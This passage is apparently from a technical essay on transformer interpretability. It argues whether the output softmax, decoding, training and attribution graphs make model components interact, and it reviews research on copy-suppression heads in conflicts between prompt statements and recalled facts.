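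This can mislead researchers who center the logits. With three tokens, centering turns X's contributions of $(1,2,0)$ into $(0,1,-1)$, so direct logit attribution would assign X no effect on $a$. Yet X changes the probability of $a$ by 11 percentage points in one direction or 6 in the other. Attributing the difference between two tokens' logits avoids the problem, but it measures only X's effect on the odds between those two tokens.

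### Why this may not count as interaction between components

By the time the output softmax runs, every component has already added its output to the residual stream, and no component reads the probabilities during that forward pass. So the softmax can't change what component X or Y does. It divides a fixed total of probability among tokens, not components.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed Luce's choice axiom, which says that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on which other items are available. Softmax satisfies the axiom, and any rule that satisfies it and gives every item a positive probability is equivalent to a softmax over some set of scores. In the table, Y cuts the probabilities of $a$ and $c$ from 0.468 to 0.107 each, so the odds between them stay even.

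People don't always choose this way. Suppose someone travels by car half the time and by red bus half the time, and the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus. If the two buses are equally attractive, the axiom implies that each option now gets a third of the trips. But the traveler will probably still take the car half the time, because the blue bus mainly replaces the red one. According to Decision Science News, Luce meant the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences, and later researchers added the similarity of items and the effects of context to the theory.

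A transformer can produce the more realistic pattern, but not through the softmax alone. If "small" and "big" each have a probability of 50%, a component that raises the logit of "large" until it is as likely as "big" will also take probability from "small". To keep "small" at 50%, some component must also lower the logit of "big" by about 0.69. As in attention, this selectivity has to come from the scores that enter the softmax.

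The output softmax also has a close relative in statistics. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed combining several probabilistic models by multiplying the probabilities they give and dividing by the total. To see the connection, write $\ell_i(t)$ for component $i$'s contribution to the logit of token $t$, and $\pi_i$ for the distribution that a softmax over this component's contributions alone would give. Then

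$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i \ell_i\Big)_t=\frac{\prod_i \pi_i(t)}{\sum_u\prod_i \pi_i(u)}$$

because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the components' separate totals cancel. In the example with two tokens, each component alone gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The products are about 0.776 and 0.014, and dividing by their total gives the 0.98 found earlier. An average of the two distributions would have stayed at 0.88. Hinton points out that a product can be much sharper than any of its experts, while an average can't be.

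Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves this identity for attention heads and works through an example in which a tiny transformer completes "The quick brown". One head adds 1.5 to the logit of "fox" and another adds 0.6 to the logit of "dog". The first head alone would give "fox" a probability of 47.3%. With both heads, that probability falls to 43.5%, even though the second head doesn't change the logit of "fox".

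According to the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025), any one expert in a product can veto an outcome by giving it a probability close to zero. In a transformer, the veto holds only if other components don't offset it. A component that gives a token odds of 1 to 1,000 subtracts about 6.9 from its log-odds, and other components can add 6.9 back. Karpowicz likewise finds that no head has an unconditional veto.

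Karpowicz describes the components as bidders in an "auction of ideas" and derives a measure of how much confidence the combined prediction has gained over its parts. In the tiny transformer, with the embedding, the two heads and the MLP layer as four separate parts, the measure is 5.56. If we count the two heads as one part, it falls to about 3.73, although every output probability stays the same. Karpowicz states this limitation. The softmax receives only the summed logits, so its output cannot depend on how many components supplied them or which ones conflicted.

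Normalization, like the output softmax, receives only a sum, yet it makes components interact. It can reverse a component's effect on a logit, and later components in the network take the result as input. After the output softmax, however, contributions are additive again in the log-odds between any two tokens, and no later component uses the result. So for a single prediction with a fixed divisor, I think the argument succeeds, and the interaction between components comes from describing their sum in terms of one token's probability.

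### The chosen token changes what follows

When a model generates text, it uses the output probabilities to pick one token. Suppose that, with greedy decoding, the logit of token $b$ is 3 higher than that of token $a$, and two components can each add 2 to the logit of $a$. With either component alone, the model still picks $b$, but with both it picks $a$. If we score the outcome as 1 when the model picks $a$ and 0 otherwise, the contrast is $1-0-0+0=1$. Each component has an effect only when the other is present, so this is a pure interaction and no change of scale removes it.

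The embedding of the chosen token is then the input at the next position, where it can affect every layer. Later positions can also attend to keys and values from earlier positions, so a component that supported a different token may still influence later text. But the output of the last MLP layer goes only to the logits, so that layer can affect later text only through the choice of token.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how much GPT-3.5's final answer depends on the choice of a single token. They generated an answer by greedy decoding, went back to each token in it, and tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. For each alternative, they sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most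 common outcome until the model wrote "Mia" at the 35th token. From then on, almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. When the model wrote "Robin" there instead, the answers were completely different.

Such abrupt changes occurred in 27% to 43% of the questions in four mathematics and knowledge datasets. They were most common, at 63%, when the model had to join the last letters of four names, and absent when it had to track coin flips. Some happened at unlikely places, such as a choice between an opening parenthesis and the word "by".

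A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), suggests that most tokens matter little. With up to 1,000 continuations sampled per alternative from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distribution of final answers changed smoothly at almost every token and jumped at only a few. Most of the smaller fluctuations in earlier data were sampling noise. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, so open-ended text could behave differently.

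Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of a single token affects success in mathematical reasoning. They took 500 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved only some of the time and picked one position in each solution where the model was especially uncertain about the next token. They then ran 128 continuations from every token with a probability of at least 1% at that position. The success rates of the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by 14.1 points at the 90th percentile.

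Part of this gap must be chance. If five tokens each had a true success rate of 50%, sampling 128 continuations from each would still show a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst. But the differences can't all be noise, because Yang and colleagues could partly predict from the model's internal vectors which token would do better, and using these predictions to choose tokens improved the results. The average effect of one choice is still probably smaller than 7 points.

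A token's effect can also depend on how an experimenter introduces it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions, compared with selecting among continuations the model had produced. A model may also restate a removed step, which would undo the effect of the removal.

None of these four studies starts from a component. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) comes closer by examining a direction inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favors frequent tokens. The paper shows three arithmetic problems in which weakening this direction to 65% of its strength changed one greedily chosen token, after which the rest of the solution also differed. In one problem, the unmodified model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The modified model wrote "invited" instead and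 included the host. The paper presents these problems as illustrations and doesn't test whether the changed token caused all of the difference, but they show that a modest change to the logits can lead to a different answer.

In mathematics, solutions often diverge at a single symbol, such as a variable, a digit or a minus sign. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that 83% of the points its method selected in competition problems fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. Two components that together change which symbol is chosen can change the rest of the solution, even though their contributions to the logits only add.

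### Training couples the components

During training, the loss for a correct token $y$ is

$$-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_t e^{z_t}$$

and its derivative with respect to the logit of token $t$ is

$$p_t-\text{target}_t$$

where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each $p_t$ depends on every logit, so the signal for one token depends on all the others. And because a logit is a sum, each component's contribution to it receives the same signal, whichever component it came from.

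Suppose the first token in the two-token example is correct. The error is 0.50 with neither component, 0.12 with one and 0.02 with both. A component that already adds 2 would receive a much weaker training signal to add more if another component also added 2. A component that supported the wrong token would increase the error and so strengthen the training signal to the others.

The same coupling occurs in products of experts. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, notes that once the data are given, one can work out the hidden state of each expert without knowing the states of the others. Learning doesn't separate in this way. For an expert $f_m$ with parameters $\theta_m$, the derivative of the log-probability of a data point $d$ is

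$$\frac{\partial \log f_m(d)}{\partial\theta_m}-\sum_c p(c)\,\frac{\partial \log f_m(c)}{\partial\theta_m}$$

The first term depends only on that expert. The second is an average over every possible data point $c$, weighted by its probability $p(c)$ under the whole product, so it depends on all the experts.

This coupling lets experts specialize, because one expert can give too much probability to something that never occurs as long as another gives it very little. When Hinton fitted 15 experts to a simple set of points, ten specialized and the other five, which the product didn't need, stayed vague. Training the experts separately at first made the product more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

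Joint training can also prevent double counting. If two components in a transformer respond to the same clue and each adds 2 to the logit, the prediction rises to 0.98 even if the clue justifies only 0.88. Training would correct this overconfidence by lowering the sum. Both components receive the same error signal, so which contribution shrinks more depends on their weights and on what else they do.

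Little of this coupling between components is specific to softmax. With a squared loss on a plain sum, the derivative for each component is the sum minus the target, so it also depends on all the other components. Softmax adds the coupling between tokens. With a separate sigmoid for each token, the gradient for one token's logit wouldn't depend on the other tokens' logits.

As a component's support for the correct token grows, the error signal shrinks for every component, so it doesn't favor a winner the way training favors the leading position in attention. Components that support the same answer use up the remaining error, much as species use up a common resource. This happens over many training steps, but not when the trained model makes a prediction, because there is then no target and no error signal.

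### Whether tokens or components compete

| Question | Tokens | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Different directions? | Not necessarily | Sometimes |
| More for one, less for another? | Yes | Not in pairwise log-odds; sometimes in probability |
| Selective reduction? | Not by softmax | No |
| Exclusion? | Yes, when the model picks one | Not by softmax |

Two tokens can lead to the same answer, as "big" and "large" often would, but they still share a fixed total of probability. As with attention weights, raising one token's logit shrinks all the other probabilities by the same factor, but never to zero. But choosing a token excludes the rest at that position, so tokens compete much as options do in a model of decisions.

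When one token's logit rises, a top-p rule can remove some of the other tokens entirely while keeping the rest. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12, and the rule keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 90%. All three stay, because the first two total only 88%. If a component adds 0.41 to the first logit, the probabilities become about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The first two now reach 90%, so the rule removes the third, and the second has a probability of about one third after the remaining two are rescaled to sum to 1.

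Two components oppose each other if one raises a token's log-odds against a rival token and the other lowers them, but neither reduces the other's contribution to those log-odds. In probability, Y reversed X's effect on token $a$. A component that added 1 only to the logit of $a$ would still have raised the probability of $a$, by 0.14 with Y present and by 0.24 without it. This difference depends on which tokens the components support, and any other source of the same logits would have had the same effect as Y.

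The softmax doesn't exclude a component on the losing side either, because its contribution remains in the logits at full size. With greedy decoding, that contribution may not affect the chosen token because the total for its side fell short. A slightly larger contribution from any other component on the same side could have changed the result.

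## What explanations miss when they hold these steps fixed

The output softmax doesn't change what any component adds to the logits, which is a reason to doubt that it makes components interact. A similar doubt applies to normalization and attention, because after a run the normalization divisors and attention weights can be held fixed, and the output is then an exact sum of the components' contributions.

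### The argument from a finished run

1. In a run that has already happened, every normalization divisor and every attention weight has one definite value.
2. If we fix these values, normalization only multiplies the stream by constants, and an attention head only adds up vectors that it computes with fixed matrices. Both steps are then linear, so they act on each term of a sum separately.
3. We can treat an MLP neuron the same way, because the ratio of its activation to its input is also a definite number.
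4. A sequence of linear steps is still linear. Apart from fixed biases, the output is therefore exactly a sum with one term for each path through the network.
5. Terms in a sum can oppose each other, but they don't interact.

It seems to follow that the components in that run did not interact.

A path starts at one token's embedding and, at each layer, either stays in the residual stream or passes through a component. If we hold the layer normalization divisors and attention weights fixed, the path's contribution is a product of fixed factors. Suppose the embedding adds 4 to one entry of the stream. If layer normalization divides that entry by 2, a head at a later position gives the token an attention weight of 0.5, and the head's matrices multiply the entry by 3, the path adds $4/2\times0.5\times3=3$ to the stream at the later position.

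In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) fixed the nonlinear factors in several families of open models, computed the resulting matrix for each input token, and multiplied it by the token's embedding. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the sum of these products matched the model's final vector to about one part in a million. But the matrices are valid only for the input that produced them, and Golden notes that they would be extremely different even a short distance from that input.

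Holding a divisor fixed also gives a different result from measuring how the output responds to a change. With the divisor fixed, the whole normalized output is attributed to the residual stream, even though scaling the stream slightly up or down would leave that output unchanged.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use fixed attention weights and divisors to build attribution graphs. They first train a substitute for the MLP layers. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons, and each can add to the outputs of several layers. The substitute isn't perfect, so they add whatever it gets wrong on a prompt as a constant, which makes the result match the model exactly on that prompt. An edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the value

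$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the paths between the two through attention heads and the residual stream. The edges into a feature add up to its input.

In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer. "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

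An attribution graph sometimes leaves out the part of the computation that matters most. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

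Holding the divisor fixed also hides any effect that passes through it. An entropy neuron would have almost no edge to the logits, because its output barely affects them when the divisor is fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a conjecture that later layers weaken old information by adding longer vectors, which raises the divisor. A graph would then show a weak edge from the old information, but no edge from the layers that weakened it.

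Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by ablating features on 20 prompts. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect on later features was 0.72. They also made the same changes to the original model and to the version with fixed normalization divisors. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer, especially in size. They suspect that the fixed divisors are responsible. They kept the original model's attention weights fixed during this comparison, so it doesn't show how much those weights would have changed.

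If attention stays fixed during a test, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph's edge between them, so only effects over several steps really test the graph.

Newer papers keep the same restriction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out features' influence on attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for an image generator and leaves to future work the question of why the model attends where it does. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), found no separate audit of how faithful these graphs are.

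### Explaining attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored part of what the graphs had left out. They describe the residual stream as a sum of features at both the querying position and the position it attends to. If the features' vectors are $q_i$ and $k_j$, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the attention score is

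$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)^{\!\top} W\Big(\sum_j k_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}q_i^{\top}Wk_j$$

plus terms for biases and errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features, and it is an interaction in the strict sense. If we remove $i$, $j$ or both and keep everything else the same, the interaction contrast of the score is exactly $q_i^{\top}Wk_j$.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally", but only in the attention-score calculations of certain heads, roughly 3% to 10% of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

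When they also fixed the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that when these patterns are not fixed, later heads make up for the change by attending to the name themselves. An experiment with fixed attention would miss this self-repair.

The method also explained how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. In the original graphs, whether the question named yellow or red, the answer depended on features at the word "banana". Different heads carried the information in the two cases, with one group attending to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

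A position's attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own. Kamath and colleagues compute the scores at all positions, but they have to inspect them by hand to learn why a head did not attend somewhere else. They also still treat normalization as linear.

### How well fixed graphs predict ablations

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues tested a graph with fixed attention weights, neuron activations and divisors. Their method, UNPACK, traces credit for a logit back to the embeddings and scores each connection between components. For a connection to an attention head, the score measures how unevenly a component adds to the head's attention scores across positions, since adding the same amount at every position would not change the attention weights. For a connection to an MLP layer, the score is the length of the vector that the component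 adds to the neurons' inputs. The paper calls these interaction scores, although they measure how strongly one component depends on another rather than an interaction contrast.

They then removed a component's output from the input to either the later attention layers or the later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They let normalization and softmax change in response. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and these effects within each layer.

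| Model | Ablations | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high for a method that never intervenes on the model. They suggest that the divisors and attention weights often change little, or at least regularly enough to preserve the ranking of the components. A shared divisor may help, because it scales all contributions at a position by the same factor.

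But a method can rank components correctly and still misjudge the size of their effects. In GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution was off by about half on average. Chen and colleagues also chose about five components per layer with widely spread scores, which makes their order easier to predict. And they removed only one component at a time, so the correlations don't show whether the effect of removing two components together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

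Recomputing a step instead of holding it fixed doesn't always improve predictions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied tools that describe a model's internal vector with only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features. Features compete for these places because of a limit in the tool, not in the model. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the tool selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, updating the selection reduced the median error in the predicted features from 0.739 to 0.121. But the updated features predicted the model's output on a grammar task less accurately, because they implied a larger change than the model made.

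Contribution can also differ from causal effect. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice", and compared them with similar prompts in which no name repeats. Earlier experiments had identified a head in layer 3 that detects repeated names. This head supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the heads that suppress the repeated name, but only 0.2% when no name was repeated. A head in layer 0 supplied 10.8% when a name was repeated and 14.7% when none was. Heads in layer 0 received a lot of credit whether or not the model had to do the task, and Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term.

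The model still needs its earliest components. Removing the embeddings from the input to the MLP layers raised perplexity by more than 1,000 at every model size. But the experiments that identified the name-detecting head replaced components' outputs with their outputs on another prompt. If a component's output is the same on both prompts, replacing it changes nothing, however much the component contributes. A causal effect therefore depends on which alternative the researcher compares with the actual run.

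### Why an exact sum doesn't rule out interaction

The exact sum in the argument is real, but it doesn't show that components don't interact. In the squaring example, A adds 1, B adds 2, and the result is $3\times3=9$. After the run, we can treat one of the two factors as the fixed number 3. The result then splits exactly into $3\times1=3$ for A and $3\times2=6$ for B, even though the interaction contrast is 4. We can do the same with any function $f$ of a total $r$ other than zero:

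$$f(r)=\frac{f(r)}{r}\cdot r$$

After the run, the fraction is a fixed number. An exact split does not rule out interaction, because any function of a sum can be split exactly, even when the terms interact.

In the small example with the head and the MLP layer, an explanation that holds the divisor fixed correctly accounts for the logit of $+1$. But it implies that the logit would be $+3$ without the MLP layer, when it would actually be $+5$.

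The run doesn't determine a unique way to split the credit. If an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 add 2 to a logit, we can hold the weight fixed and credit the components that produced the value, or hold the value fixed and credit the components that produced the weight. Attribution graphs take the first option, while UNPACK gives a third of the credit to the components behind each of the query, key and value.

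An interaction contrast compares four outcomes, at most one of which comes from the actual run. A claim that two components interact is therefore about alternatives to that run, but it is still a claim about the actual model, because the model's weights and formulas determine what would happen in each alternative. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses fixed contributions to rank attention heads, but measures the effect of an intervention separately rather than assuming that the contributions add up to it.

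Ablations can also miss a component's contribution without the kind of redundancy seen in attention self-repair. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who survives by ducking when a boulder rolls down a mountain. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component might subtract 2 from a logit directly and cause a later component to add 2. Ablating the first component would leave the logit unchanged, but writing its effect as a sum over paths could show both contributions.

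### Which claims about competition need alternatives

Once we have chosen how to divide credit among components, a single run can show that two of them push a logit in different directions. Rana makes this kind of claim about competing pressures on a forbidden word, and we can support it while holding the divisors and attention weights fixed.

Whether two inputs compete depends on what would happen to one if the other changed. Suppose a softmax head and a sigmoid head both give two positions weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are also the same. With the weights fixed, the two heads make identical contributions. But raising the first position's score lowers the second position's weight only in the softmax head. Whether a reduction is selective also depends on what would happen if the inputs changed.

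We can sometimes see exclusion in a single run, for example when greedy decoding picks another token or sparsemax gives a position zero weight. But to say that a particular competing token or position caused it, we need to know what would have happened without that competitor.

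## A test case: recalled facts against statements in the prompt

A prompt may contradict something the model learned in training. If the prompt says that Google developed the iPhone and then asks who did, the model can repeat "Google" or answer "Apple". Interpretability researchers have studied this conflict more closely than any other inside language models, and many describe it as a competition.

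### Heads for and against the false word

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that misstated a country's capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. They used direct logit attribution to find heads that favored either the stated city or the learned one, and multiplied one head's value vectors by different factors. In Pythia-1.4B, a factor of −0.7 on a single "memory head" made the model give the stated city in 88% of cases and the learned one in 4%. A negative factor reverses what the head adds, so this is a stronger intervention than an ablation. It was harder to make the model give the learned city more often.

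Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, independently studied the same conflict with many kinds of facts. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They gave 10,000 such prompts to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and repeated the analysis in Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 Small ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of the prompts.

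They also scored each head by direct logit attribution, taking its contribution to the false word's logit minus its contribution to the true word's. Most heads had little effect on this difference. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favored the false word, including L9H6 and L9H9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9). Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, strongly favored the true word and together accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution to the difference in its favor.

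When Ortu and colleagues ablated heads L10H7 and L11H10 together, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The drop is only 3.5 percentage points, but it is about 84% of the model's factual answers.

These two heads attend mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and they lower the logit of "Google". The heads on the other side also attend mainly to "Google". The two heads' average contributions to the false word's logit were −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the network. They don't raise the true word's logit, which gets less from them than from the average head in their layers, so the true word gains on the false one only because the false word's logit falls.

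Ortu and colleagues also strengthened the effect. In GPT-2 Small, they multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the false word by 5 in heads L10H7 and L11H10, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. They changed the weights after the softmax, so no other position lost any weight, and a head's total could exceed one. The increase in factual answers therefore doesn't come from positions sharing a fixed total.

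*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with other factors. When the same two attention weights were set to zero, GPT-2 Small gave 65 factual answers to the 10,000 prompts, the same 0.65% as in the ablation. The two heads' influence on the answer therefore seems to depend on how much weight they give this one word.

### How copy suppression works

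McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already examined L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it lowers the logits of words that the model is about to copy. They describe three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. This prediction is in the residual stream from which L10H7 computes its query. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head gives that position a lot of weight.
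3. The head's value and output matrices turn what it reads there into a vector that lowers the logit of "love". Another word, such as "war", can then take the lead.

The head's weights support this description. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, if L10H7 attends only to that token, the token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96% of them, if the head's query comes from the prediction of that token alone, the query matches the token's own key best. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

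This differs from adding opposed contributions. Suppose, for example, that a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "love", and a suppression head would subtract 4 if all its weight were on "love". Without the copying head, the suppression head gives "love" a weight of 0.1. With the copying head, the score of "love" rises by 2.2, and the weight becomes 0.5.

| Heads at work | Weight on "love" | Logit of "love" |
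|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 0 |
| Copying head only | | +3 |
| Suppression head only | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Both | 0.5 | +1 |

The interaction contrast, $1-3-(-0.4)+0=-1.6$, is how much the copying head changes the suppression head's contribution. If we hold the weight at 0.5, the suppression head alone gives −2, and the contrast is zero.

When the copying head predicts a word, the suppression head has a larger effect, and it lowers that word's logit. If a third head adds 2 to the logit of "war", it adds 2 in every row. A plain sum can't produce this pattern, because its terms don't depend on one another. A common divisor can't either, because it would shrink the support for "war" and "love" by the same factor.

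McDougall and colleagues tested the dependence with sentences that mention John and Mary and then break off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "John". L9H6 and L9H9 are among the heads that copy this name. The researchers replaced what the suppression heads L10H7 and L11H10 receive from the copying heads with activations from other prompts. The suppression heads had favored "John", but after the replacement they gave both names about the same weight. Adding more of L9H9's output to their queries increased their attention to "John". The increase also occurred with the LayerNorm divisor frozen, so it doesn't depend on rescaling.

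L9H6 and L9H9 are also two of the four heads that promote the false word in Ortu and colleagues' experiment. Copying "Google" probably triggers its suppression in the same way, but neither group tested this on prompts with false facts.

The second step is also not fully understood. When McDougall and colleagues computed the attention scores from only the part of the residual stream that points toward each word's unembedding vector, they recovered 25% of the head's effect. The copying heads' outputs must carry some other signal that makes the suppression heads attend to them, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

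L11H10's effect depends on L10H7's. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's logit, the model predicts that word less strongly, so L11H10 has less to suppress. If L10H7 is removed, L11H10 partly compensates. Both heads also contribute to self-repair. When the researchers ablated the heads that copy the name, L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the name's logit less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later attention heads. Self-repair through layer normalization's divisor doesn't require particular heads to respond in this way.

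### False statements or copies in general

L10H7 and L11H10 appear to suppress true statements as well as false ones, although the results of Ortu and colleagues might suggest that these heads recognize falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true word in the first sentence, so that the prompt read, in effect, "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have done little harm. But when they multiplied the attention weights by 10, both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B gave the true word in less than 70% of cases. Pythia mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead.

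This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general, as McDougall and colleagues proposed. It also means that strengthening them won't reliably make a model more truthful.

Some of the apparent recall may be copying too. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 Small, the subject contains the true word, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". With the weights multiplied by 10, the model gave the true word in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither word. So for many prompts, weakening one copied word may just have let the model copy another. Pythia-6.9B relied less on such hints. In prompts without them, strengthening the heads still raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

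Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also reproduced the main results in both models but found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model gives correctly when nothing contradicts them. GPT-2 Small gave the correct fact for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again, and the same heads still stood out.

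They then replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 Small gave the true word about half the time without any intervention, which suggests that the repeated wording had encouraged copying. The table shows the results when they also multiplied the two heads' attention weights by 5.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True word | 2,158 | 2,751 |
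| False word | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

The number of false answers fell by about 2,000, but the number of true answers rose by only about 600. We would expect this if the heads lower the false answer's score without raising the true answer's. Dotsinski and colleagues call this intervention an ablation, although it strengthens the heads.

They are more skeptical about how far the results generalize. In GPT-2 Small, strengthening the heads made the true word the more common answer in only three subject areas, all related to cars, computers or telecommunications. Product names in the two largest of these areas usually begin with the company's name. In Llama 3.1 8B, only one head strongly favored the false word, and support for the true word was spread over many heads. Disabling that one head, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the true word, modestly raised the share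 of factual answers, from 15% to 22%.

In a later version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found weaker suppression heads in Llama 2 7B and 13B than in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that models with more heads divide the work among them. Averaging may also hide some specialized heads. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favored the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

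### Layers that correct one another

Copy suppression is one case of a later component opposing what an earlier one wrote. Patrawala and colleagues found negative cosines between the outputs of neighboring layers in five of seven model families, which could mean that such opposition is common. A negative cosine shows only that two outputs oppose each other, so to test whether one depends on the other, the researchers changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received.

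Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made the next layer oppose that direction less, and in some cases write in the direction of the removed output. These layers therefore respond to the layer before them. Removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the results for smaller changes are more informative.

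The next layer also cancels some directions in the earlier layer's output and strengthens others, which a common divisor couldn't do. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer by a linear function and looked at the 50 directions that made up the largest part of the earlier layer's output. In many of these directions, adding one unit caused the next layer to subtract about one unit. In others, the next layer added about half a unit more. Between neighboring layers that didn't oppose each other, most responses were close to zero.

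MLP layers seem to make most of these corrections, since their outputs oppose those of both the preceding attention layer and the preceding MLP layer. Attention layers mostly reinforce one another. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that one layer adds several interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones.

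The study makes it more plausible that directed opposition is widespread, but it doesn't show that copy suppression is. GPT-2, where researchers understand copy suppression best, is one of the two families in which neighboring layers don't systematically oppose each other. The correction also grew almost in proportion to the earlier layer's output. A layer that subtracts a fixed fraction of that output along certain directions would behave this way, and this linear response needs neither a softmax nor a divisor.

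### Which step does the work

The findings involve different relations between components, and different steps of the computation produce them.

| Finding | Relation | Step responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Some heads raise the false word's logit and others lower it | Opposition | Only the sum |
| Suppression heads attend to a word because earlier heads predict it | Dependence, and interaction when both groups are ablated | Query-key match, which softmax turns into a weight |
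| L11H10 takes over when L10H7 is missing | Dependence, and probably interaction | The same attention step |
| Ablating both suppression heads cuts factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65% | A joint effect; interaction unknown | Changed logits, then the choice of the top token |
| Multiplying attention weights by 5 raises factual answers to 50% | A larger opposed contribution | Changed logits, then the choice of the top token |
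| Neighboring layers partly cancel each other | Opposition and dependence | Mostly MLP layers; activation functions not tested separately |

The attention softmax matters in copy suppression because it converts a higher score into a larger weight. The fact that the weights sum to one matters less, since the extra weight on "love" may come mostly from an attention sink. The query and key matrices determine which word the head suppresses.

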